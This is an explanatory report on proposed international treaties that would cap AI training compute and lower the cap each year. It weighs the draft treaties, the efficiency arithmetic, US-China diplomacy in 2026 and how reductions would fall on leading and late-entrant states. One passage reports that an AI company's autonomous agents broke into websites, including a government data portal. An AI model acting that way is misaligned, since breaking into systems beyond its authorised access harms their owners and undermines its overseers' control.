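# Would rival states accept a limit on AI computing power that keeps falling?

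## What is a falling compute cap, and who has proposed one?

A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Companies train the models behind chatbots and coding assistants by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and models trained with more computation have so far generally been more capable. The chips are expensive and few factories can make them, so several writers on AI risk have proposed that governments hold back dangerous models by limiting the computation used to train them. A falling compute cap comes down over the years because researchers keep finding ways to train a stronger model with the same number of operations.

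No treaty sets a falling cap on AI computing power. The proposals come from researchers and campaigners who believe that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction, and the most detailed proposal relies on the United States and China to lead. A falling cap is harder for two rivals to agree on than a fixed one because each government has to accept this year's limit and also believe that the other will accept a lower one next year. The evidence on whether they would do so is indirect and comes from draft treaties, formal models of bargaining, older agreements on weapons and pollution, and current diplomacy.

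### Why a fixed cap grows looser

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses a hundred times as much compute as one of 10^24 FLOP.

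A FLOP total, which is an amount of computation, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100 chip, which treaty drafters use as a yardstick, performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, calculates how long a small cluster would take to reach different FLOP totals. Sixteen H100s, using 8-bit numbers and running at half their top speed, need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the same speed per chip, reaching 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days would take about 11,700 H100s.

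A compute cap limits the number of operations used to train a model, but its supporters worry about what the finished model can do. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of training compute yields. As methods and data improve, efficiency rises, so developers can train the same model with fewer operations or a better model with the same number. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates of the yearly reduction in the operations needed for the same model, ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimates on test scores, and they are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

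The effect on a treaty is simple to write down. Suppose the cap starts at C, efficiency multiplies by g each year, and the parties divide the cap by d each year. After t years, a run at the cap does the work that C × (g/d)^t operations would have done at the start. If the parties leave the cap alone, d is 1 and this quantity grows g-fold every year. If d equals g, it stays at C: the number in the treaty keeps falling while the strongest lawful model gets no stronger and no weaker. Only when d is larger than g do the permitted models become weaker than before. So a good deal of what people describe as lowering the cap is an attempt to stand still. (The formula treats efficiency as a single number that rises equally for every developer and at every scale, which is surely not quite true, but it is good enough for following the argument.)

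Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to cap capability directly, but they settled for compute because no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A government can measure compute in advance, but it is an imperfect proxy for capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the main ways developers can improve capability with little or no extra training compute. They can let a finished model work for longer on each question, train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, or fine-tune an existing model with a little further training, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the original. The extra time a finished model spends on each question doesn't count as training compute, so even a steep cut to a training cap would not limit it.

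### An illustrative case

In this invented example, State A's largest training run so far is 10^27 FLOP, State B's is 10^26 and State C's is 10^24. A is a compute-rich state, because its firms and agencies own much of the world's AI computing capacity. C is a late entrant, because it has little capacity when the cap begins and hopes to build more. The three agree on a cap of 10^26 FLOP and divide it by three every year, because they assume that efficiency triples every year.

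| Years after the start | Falling cap (FLOP) | What a run at a fixed cap of 10^26 would be worth, in start-year FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^25 | 3×10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^25 | 9×10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 | 2.7×10^27 |
| 4 | 1.2×10^24 | 8.1×10^27 |

The right-hand column shows the problem with a fixed cap. A little over two years after signing, anyone training at a fixed 10^26 could match the model that A built with 10^27, ten times the treaty's starting limit. Under the falling cap, B's largest run equals the starting limit, so B may not repeat it after the first reduction. C can initially make its largest run a hundred times bigger, but after four years only about a fifth bigger. If the parties divided the cap by six each year instead of three, it would stand at about 1.7×10^25 after one year and 4.6×10^23 after three, less than half of C's largest run.

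### The proposals

The clearest early call for a falling compute cap is one sentence in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He was responding to an open letter that had asked for a six-month pause. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and a ceiling on training compute, which governments would "move downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He did not say what the ceiling should be, how fast it should fall, or who should decide. He wrote that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, and that there could be no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and much of the early argument among readers was about that line.

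*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written at the AI company Conjecture, proposes a treaty with two compute thresholds. States would prohibit AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems above a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. Under Article III, the parties would recognise that dangerous systems will need less computing power as algorithms improve, and would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold.

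This commits the parties to a lower cap less firmly than Miotti's summary of the article suggests. In the summary, he writes that the thresholds "will need to be lowered over time". The article itself requires the parties to meet and review, but sets no schedule, rate or voting rule. Article VI gives the job of adjusting the thresholds to an international agency, but the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating one. The agency could also lift the moratorium, given compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. People who write about treaties use the word "ratchet" for a limit that is meant to tighten over time and not loosen. Miotti expects the thresholds to tighten in this way, but his draft has no mechanism to ensure that they do.

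Article II prohibits possessing and using systems above the Moratorium Threshold, as well as developing them. If the article is read literally, each reduction in the cap would outlaw models that their owners had trained lawfully the year before, so those owners would have good reason to fight it. The treaty would be easy to start and fairly easy to leave. It would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, and a state could withdraw on six months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

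MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It would set a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, for post-training, which means further training of an existing model, including any made before the agreement. The limit is lower because between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025, and developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them. No government can stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making large improvements. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

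Miotti's draft also uses the figure 10^24, but it counts operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, while Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher. Negotiators would have to agree on a counting rule before any number could mean the same thing in two countries.

The MIRI limit was low for its year. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. They set the limit below that partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress. They would also restrict research into better training methods, so the cap would need to fall less than in a treaty without such restrictions. A technical body could raise or lower the thresholds, subject to a veto by either leading government, and could approve exceptions above the cap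 for purposes such as medical technology. The cap would therefore not necessarily keep falling. Barnett, one of the four drafters of the MIRI agreement, argues in a later paper that once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, the threshold must come down.

The drafters later chose a smaller governing council. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits but a fifteen-member Executive Council, made up of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten members elected by a conference of all the parties. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority. In the November 2025 text, the council starts with two members, the United States and China. It can take new decisions only by consensus,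 so neither government can be outvoted on its own training limits, as it could have been under the earlier version. Either member can also block the technical body, whose Director-General the council appoints for four years. Scher and colleagues argue that the small council reflects where AI power lies and keeps the agreement flexible, since fewer governments have to consent to a change. The flexibility argument is plausible for changes both governments want, but much weaker when one of them would rather keep the cap where it is.

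These drafts are evidence of what their writers think would be safe, not of what any government would sign. The writers are frank that the figures are rough, and the MIRI team describes its numbers as best guesses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and shows how widely the figures vary. Only four give a figure for the ban; the other four concentrate on verification and leave the threshold open. The MIRI draft sets the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, and a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button" sets it at 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, both set it at 10^27, with licensing starting at 10^25.

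The highest of these caps is a thousand times the lowest. Cutting the cap threefold each year would take more than six years to cover that gap, so a dispute over the starting number could easily matter more than one over the rate. In the illustrative case, a cap of 10^27 would leave even A's record run lawful, whereas a cap of 10^24 would stop A and B from repeating their largest runs and hold C at its current level. Miotti's own figure rose a thousandfold between his 2023 draft and *A Narrow Path* in 2025, although he anticipates a falling cap in his Article III. The two documents differ in design, which limits the comparison, but the increase suggests that it is hard to keep proposing a low cap while the largest runs keep growing.

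### Limits on training runs and limits on chips

A cap on training runs restricts what a state does with its chips, while a cap on chips owned restricts how many it has. If only training runs are capped, a state may own any number of chips and use them to run existing models. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run each copy.

The best-known hardware number in the MIRI draft is a threshold for monitoring, not a cap on ownership. Scher and colleagues would forbid any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside declared and monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is the quantity of other chips that matches the computing speed of one H100. Each party would have 120 days to bring every larger cluster into such a site, where inspectors can check what the chips are doing. Private owners would keep their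 property, and the large data centres could stay where they are.

Other proposals come closer to limiting the hardware itself. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, *A Narrow Path* would ban processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, and *Keep the Future Human* would ban those above 10^20 FLOP/s. The lower limit is roughly the combined top speed of 10,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Koopmanschap and Barten also list caps on chip production in two of the eight, the MIRI draft and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

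Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the chips are left in place, a state that decided to break the agreement could move quickly, because its data centres would already be built. If the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time because they want people to be able to keep using existing AI.

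As the cap falls, smaller clusters can break it. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, working at the rate in the MIRI calculation, would reach the illustrative starting cap of 10^26 FLOP in about twelve days and the fourth-year cap of 1.2×10^24 in three and a half hours. Reaching the cap within a hundred days would take about 11,700 H100s at the start and about 145 after four reductions. Scher and colleagues make the general point that if efficiency triples each year, inspectors have to watch clusters a third of the size each year to keep the same assurance about what anyone could train. Parties that agree only to limit training runs will therefore have to count smaller and smaller groups of chips.

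## Are the United States and China willing to discuss limits?

By late November 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk regularly about the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious accidents. Neither had agreed to slow its own development, and neither had publicly proposed a limit on AI computing power, fixed or falling.

Politicians use words like "guardrails" for all of these steps, which obscures how much they differ. A government that tells its rival about an accident gives up a little secrecy. If it also slows development, it has to hope that the rival slows too. A numerical cap requires much more: a shared way of counting operations, foreign inspectors in the data centres and, if the cap is to fall, consent to cuts whose size nobody yet knows. Nearly all the evidence on the two governments' positions comes from their officials' public statements, and they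 might accept more or less in a private negotiation than those statements suggest.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology, and the delegations issued no joint statement. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement probably required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine. A compute cap would require both to give up something they are building.

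Little more happened until President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" that would mainly serve to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The two governments' interests coincide fairly well on that goal because it involves restraining third parties, whereas a cap would require them to restrain each other.

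The first session took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September as part of the two countries' existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent chaired the session with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. This arrangement makes meetings easy to organise, since the same people already meet about tariffs. But negotiators of a training limit would need the consent of the armed forces and intelligence services, which trade officials might not be able to get.

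Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 26 September Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, gave the results: a dialogue for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House described the outcome in similar terms but called the technology "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. (The treaty drafters use "superintelligence" for future systems far more capable than people, so the American wording should not be read as a sign that the two governments are negotiating about those.)

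The United States and China could use an incident channel to warn each other about break-ins by AI agents. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar break-in was not a deliberate attack. Both governments gain from a quick warning in such a case, whichever is ahead. But they have settled little about how the channel would work. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in the same article, asked whether an "incident" includes a stolen model or a market crash, and who would staff each end. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*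 (2026) noted that the public statements also did not specify what would happen after an alert.

Bessent described a slightly wider agenda in a 10 November speech, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

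Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the meeting referred to keeping AI under human control, but a Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, notes that it mentioned no specific limits on military systems. So the claim that China accepted a rule for its armed forces rests on one American official's television interview. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

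The two governments set the second round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site UDN. On 24 November, the introduction to a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), described the round as upcoming. Both accounts predate the meeting, so the results on record are those from September and Shenzhen.

### Would either government slow down?

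Trump spent most of 2026 arguing against limits. In September, when he agreed to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he added that "we have to watch it". Then on 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us".

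This was a change of tone, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treats it as one of the few significant announcements of the trip. Trump gave no details of content, timing or method, and his words could describe a shared list of safety tests or a hotline. His phrase "the two of us" fits the structure of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, where the United States and China begin as the only council members, but the substance of his remarks does not, because a cap on training is meant to control the technology. At the same briefing, Trump said he would keep pushing for new data centres in the United States and would not allow American companies to build them abroad. That policy is meant to increase computing power at home, which would be strange for a government preparing to restrict its use.

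Some of the pressure in the other direction comes from inside the industry. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than people, and wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path". According to VOA, Wang was asking for technology that gives people more autonomy, and he proposed no limit on training. But Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted the essay with a call to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and said that Congress could not wait until 2027.

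Wang's essay shows that a senior executive will state the danger in public, which makes it harder to dismiss treaty advocates as outsiders who do not understand the technology. It is weak evidence that his company would accept a cap, because an executive can sincerely want the whole industry to change course and still expect his own firm to train the next model on schedule, for the same reason a government can. Ansari did ask for a halt, but she belongs to the opposition party and does not speak for the administration that would have to negotiate one.

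As an intermediate step, both governments could regulate the release of AI systems without limiting training compute. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is consistent with this. If the two governments later required the tests, some releases would be delayed. But companies could keep training larger models in the meantime, so the requirement would be more certain to delay public access to AI than to slow its development.

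### How a cap might look from Beijing

Chinese leaders have been readier than Trump to call for safeguards. Xi urged them at the White House on 24 September while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi again said that AI must always remain under human control. He risked little by asking for safeguards that Trump was likely to refuse, and the principle of "human control" is too general to determine how many computing operations to allow. Even so, public resistance to limits has come mainly from Washington.

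Chinese officials object to the United States talking about shared risk while imposing restrictions aimed at China. On 12 November, an editorial summarised in China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) called it contradictory for Washington to promote cooperation on AI while limiting high-technology exports. The state-run newspaper said that cooperation should come first and competition should stay within bounds. A day later, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked American visitors for more dialogue on AI and criticised turning technology into a matter of security and politics, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

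On 16 November a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that states should not form closed, exclusive groups around it. China News Service reported her answer in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026). The same day, three days before Trump and Xi met, the American commerce department issued rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

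None of these officials was talking about a compute cap, so we can only infer what they would say about one. But Beijing would have reason to be suspicious, because a cap would limit the same chips that the United States refuses to sell to China, and the proposal would probably come from Washington. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 20 November Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese negotiator who had read that interview would also reasonably ask whether an American cap was another way of keeping the lead.

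The earlier illustrative case shows how a falling cap could favor the leader. State A's largest training run was ten times the starting cap, and State B's was equal to it. Suppose that A may keep using its model and that the cap falls just fast enough to offset algorithmic progress. B could then never train a stronger model than it could on the first day, and A's existing model would stay ahead for as long as the treaty lasted. To B, A would seem to be ending the competition just after winning it. A would also lose something, because it could no longer use its larger stock of chips to extend its lead, and it is harder to say which state would give up more. B would want either a higher cap or some restriction on A's existing model, and A would have reason to refuse both.

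Chinese scholars have not gone as far as this in public. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, suggested in May that the two governments leave the export of high-end chips to separate meetings, which might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. That is sensible advice for talks about accidents or youth employment, which he also had in mind. It would not work for a compute cap, because negotiators would first need to know how many chips each side has and may acquire. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, addressed the November chip rules directly, saying that the United States should take concrete steps to deal with the problems it had introduced, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If his view is common in Beijing, China would expect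 relief from the controls before, or at least during, any discussion of a limit.

### Why the size of the lead matters

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, thinks Trump could approve the AI discussions because he is confident the United States is ahead. A large lead would make a limit on training less risky to accept. If country A is two years ahead of country B, and B trains secretly for three months before A finds out, A keeps most of its lead. If A is only three months ahead, it loses its whole lead in that time. A government in a close race therefore needs faster and more reliable detection before it can safely stop training, and it has more to fear from a mistake.

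A wide lead makes a limit harder for the state behind to accept. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, Washington has room to slow down, but Beijing has a strong reason to wait until it has caught up. China has also ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it may buy under licence, while it tries to build its own supply, so an offer of chips in return for restraint is less attractive than it sounds. As the gap closes, Beijing has less reason to object to a limit and Washington has more. Both might accept a limit at some point in between, but they would have to agree on how large the gap is, and each has reasons to hide its best work.

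The agreement on military decisions avoids these problems. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and he was right, because a commander can keep a human in charge whatever computer he uses. The incident channel has the same advantage. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". This is one analyst's judgement, but nothing the two governments did in 2026 counts against it.

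A falling cap would also have to stay in force after the leaders who signed it left office. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Trump's term ends in January 2029. If the two presidents signed a treaty at the start of 2027 and the cap fell once a year, Trump's successor would have to carry out almost every reduction. Even the two countries' trade truce, which deals with much more familiar issues, runs only until 10 January 2027.

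## Which states would lose most from each reduction?

A government asked to carry out a reduction will compare its own loss with its rivals'. The comparison depends on whether every state faces the same limit. Miotti, like Scher and colleagues, sets one ceiling for all parties, which is simple, but negotiators on weapons and pollution have often given different states different limits. In the illustrative case, the winners and losers are quite different under three rules for setting limits. State A's largest training run so far is 10^27 FLOP, State B's is 10^26 and State C's is 10^24, and efficiency triples every year.

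### One ceiling for everyone

Suppose the ceiling starts at 10^26 FLOP and the parties divide it by three each year. On signing, A would be limited to a tenth of the compute it used in its record run, and after two years to about a ninetieth. B would lose nothing on signing, but would be limited to a third of its record after one year and a ninth after two. If C's runs never grew, the ceiling would take about 4.2 years to fall to their level.

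But C hopes to grow. If it would otherwise triple its largest run every year, it meets the falling ceiling after about 2.1 years, at 10^25 FLOP. From then on, C loses most of the growth it had planned, as each reduction pushes its largest permitted run back towards its original size. It can still do runs of that original size until four years have passed.

Counting operations also exaggerates how fast A's loss grows. The cuts only offset rising efficiency, so A's new models stay a factor of 10 behind its record, measured at start-year efficiency, and fall no further. The growing loss is the improvement A would have made without the treaty. If A had also tripled its largest run each year, it would have reached 9×10^27 FLOP after two years, 810 times the ceiling. B would have reached 81 times the ceiling, while C would still be just under it. On this measure A loses most from every reduction,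 and Scher and colleagues list the surrender of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

### Equal percentage cuts

The parties could instead give each state an allowance equal to its largest run so far and cut every allowance by two thirds a year. These equal percentage cuts would keep A's allowance at ten times B's and a thousand times C's, so B would have to accept second place for the life of the treaty. The table compares this rule with the single ceiling, and with an exemption that lets C triple its largest run each year for four years before it has to cut.

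| Rule | State | Limit at the start (FLOP) | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ceiling | A, B and C | 10^26 | 1.1×10^25 | 1.2×10^24 |
| Equal percentage cuts | A | 10^27 | 1.1×10^26 | 1.2×10^25 |
| Equal percentage cuts | B | 10^26 | 1.1×10^25 | 1.2×10^24 |
| Equal percentage cuts | C | 10^24 | 1.1×10^23 | 1.2×10^22 |
| Exemption for C | A and B | 10^26 | 1.1×10^25 | 1.2×10^24 |
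| Exemption for C | C | 10^24 | 9×10^24 | 8.1×10^25 |

B's own limit is the same under all three rules, so B would have no reason to prefer one if it cared only about what it could train itself. In practice it would surely object to equal cuts, because A could train with ten times as much computing power, and it might object to the exemption for the same reason once C pulled ahead of it.

Equal cuts also restrain the strongest models less. A could keep training models as good as its best so far, which the single ceiling forbids. To hold A to the same level and keep the proportions, the parties would have to start A at 10^26 FLOP, B at 10^25 and C at 10^23. B and C would each give up a factor of 10 on the first day just to preserve A's lead.

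If allowances depend on past runs, a government that expects negotiations also has a reason to order one more enormous run before they begin. Negotiators could avoid this by choosing the proportions directly, as the naval powers did for battleships in 1922, but then they would have to argue openly about what share each state deserves.

### Letting late entrants grow first

The exemption in the table resembles the grace period that developing countries received in the ozone treaty. It does almost nothing for C in the first two years, when C stays below the common ceiling anyway. After three years C may train with 2.7×10^25 FLOP, about seven times as much as A or B, and after four years it may use 66 times as much. With four years of better algorithms, a run at that four-year limit would be equivalent to about 6.6×10^27 start-year FLOP, more than six times A's old record.

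So an exemption of two years would be nearly worthless to C, and one of four years could make it the leading developer. Three years would bring it close to A's record. A shorter exemption or slower permitted growth would reduce the danger, but A and B would still have to trust C to start cutting at the moment when it had most to lose by doing so. (All this assumes that C can get the chips, which is doubtful for most countries today.)

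A and B cannot simply leave C out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere. These estimates are rough, but the ability to catch up gives late entrants some bargaining power over a treaty that the two leaders would mostly write.

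### How the real shares compare

AI computing power is very unevenly distributed. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 from customs and production records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's findings, puts China's share of the chips by number higher, at 18%, but those chips are weaker on average. In an older count of large chip clusters, from May 2025, Epoch AI reported that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance and China 15%.

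Most other countries have very little AI computing power. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* puts the European Union's share below 5%. A Hindi explainer from the Indian news outlet ABP Live puts India's at 1.6% but gives no source. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) noted in June that Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. All of Europe's major reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves the AI company Anthropic.

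These figures describe chips, and the illustrative case describes training runs, so the 7-to-1 American advantage does not translate directly into the 10-to-1 gap between A and B. Training is even more concentrated. Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch's database of notable models shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. The American lead in model capabilities is smaller than the lead in chips. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, relays an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would put American models about 13 months ahead. Chinese developers make up roughly half of that lead by training on the outputs of American models. If this is right, Washington would be giving up a very large hardware advantage that has put American models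 about half a year ahead.

The estimates for China are also uncertain because it is unclear how many chips smugglers have brought in. Epoch's median estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If allowances depended on how many chips a state owned, China would have to admit to the smuggled chips to claim a larger allowance. If it hid them, it would begin the treaty with an undeclared stock.

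National allowances would also need a rule for deciding which country's allowance each training run counts against. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can rent many clusters remotely, so a cluster's location does not determine who uses it. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has been using 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud company, according to NDTV. A large training run there could count against the allowance of Malaysia, China, or the country where the cloud company has its headquarters. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find similar mismatches throughout the industry. Swiss companies hold nine of the positions they record in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland, while Vietnam hosts four and its own firms hold one. They add that neither hosting an activity nor being home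 to the company behind it gives a government control by itself. A single ceiling avoids most of this trouble because it applies to the run, regardless of where it takes place or who pays for it.

### What a training cap leaves alone

State A would keep several advantages under any of the three rules. The most obvious is the model it has already trained, which the draft by Scher and colleagues would let it keep using. Late entrants would also benefit from existing models whose developers have published the weights. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in 2026, and anyone with enough chips can run it. But if a state keeps its best model secret, only that state benefits from it.

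A would also keep its chips for running models, and these may matter more than the training runs it gives up. Epoch AI found that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories, so a training cap would leave much of the existing stock in use. That stock is also growing more useful. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. If two states are allowed to use equally good models and one has seven times the computing power, it can run roughly seven times as many copies, and could use them for weapons design, intelligence analysis or ordinary business.

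Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches people at almost any mental task. If he is right, China would mind losing larger training runs less than the United States would. It would be more concerned about the American advantage in running models, which a training cap would not reduce. A Chinese negotiator might therefore care more about the export controls than about the cap.

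Skilled people and good data become more valuable when nobody can make up for a lack of them with more computation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) because its developers selected and cleaned its training data carefully. The difference is large, although it doesn't mean that OLMo used 90 times less training compute. China has more than a billion internet users to supply data, while NDTV notes that Western companies dominate the global datasets. Late entrants are weaker in both talent and data. India, with its large technical workforce, might do better than its 1.6% share of compute suggests, although the research restrictions in the draft by Scher and colleagues would stop it from using some of that talent.

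### The late entrants' case

GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) observes that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, but two countries largely control the infrastructure behind it. To other countries, a cap can look like a rule the leaders wrote after they had already benefited from not having one. The leaders trained their largest models when no limit applied, and they kept those models, earned money from them and learned how to build better ones. Now they would tell everyone else that such training is too dangerous.

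Governments have made this complaint about nuclear weapons for more than half a century. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognises only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because only they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, these states may have peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties, including the five, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India has never signed, and its governments have argued that the treaty grants a permanent privilege based on an arbitrary date. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, published an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid* after the country's nuclear tests in 1998. Many states that did sign complain that the five have kept the treaty's benefits but neglected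 the promise to disarm.

Scher and colleagues model their preamble on the nuclear treaty, but their limit is fairer in one respect, because it also bars the United States and China from new training runs above the threshold. The way they would run the agreement still divides states into two classes. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve a medium-sized training run in India or Brazil, but neither country would have the same power over a run in California. The two-member council would choose which other states, if any, to invite to its discussions. A government that thought the terms unfair would have to accept them or stay outside the agreement and lose access to AI chips.

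The governments of late entrants have said little about compute caps, but their statements on AI policy favor wider access to AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India said that governance also means ensuring access for everyone, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. In July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which China drafted and more than 140 states co-sponsored. A treaty like the MIRI draft would therefore put China in an awkward position, because it has championed these countries' access to AI and would be one of the two governments restricting it.

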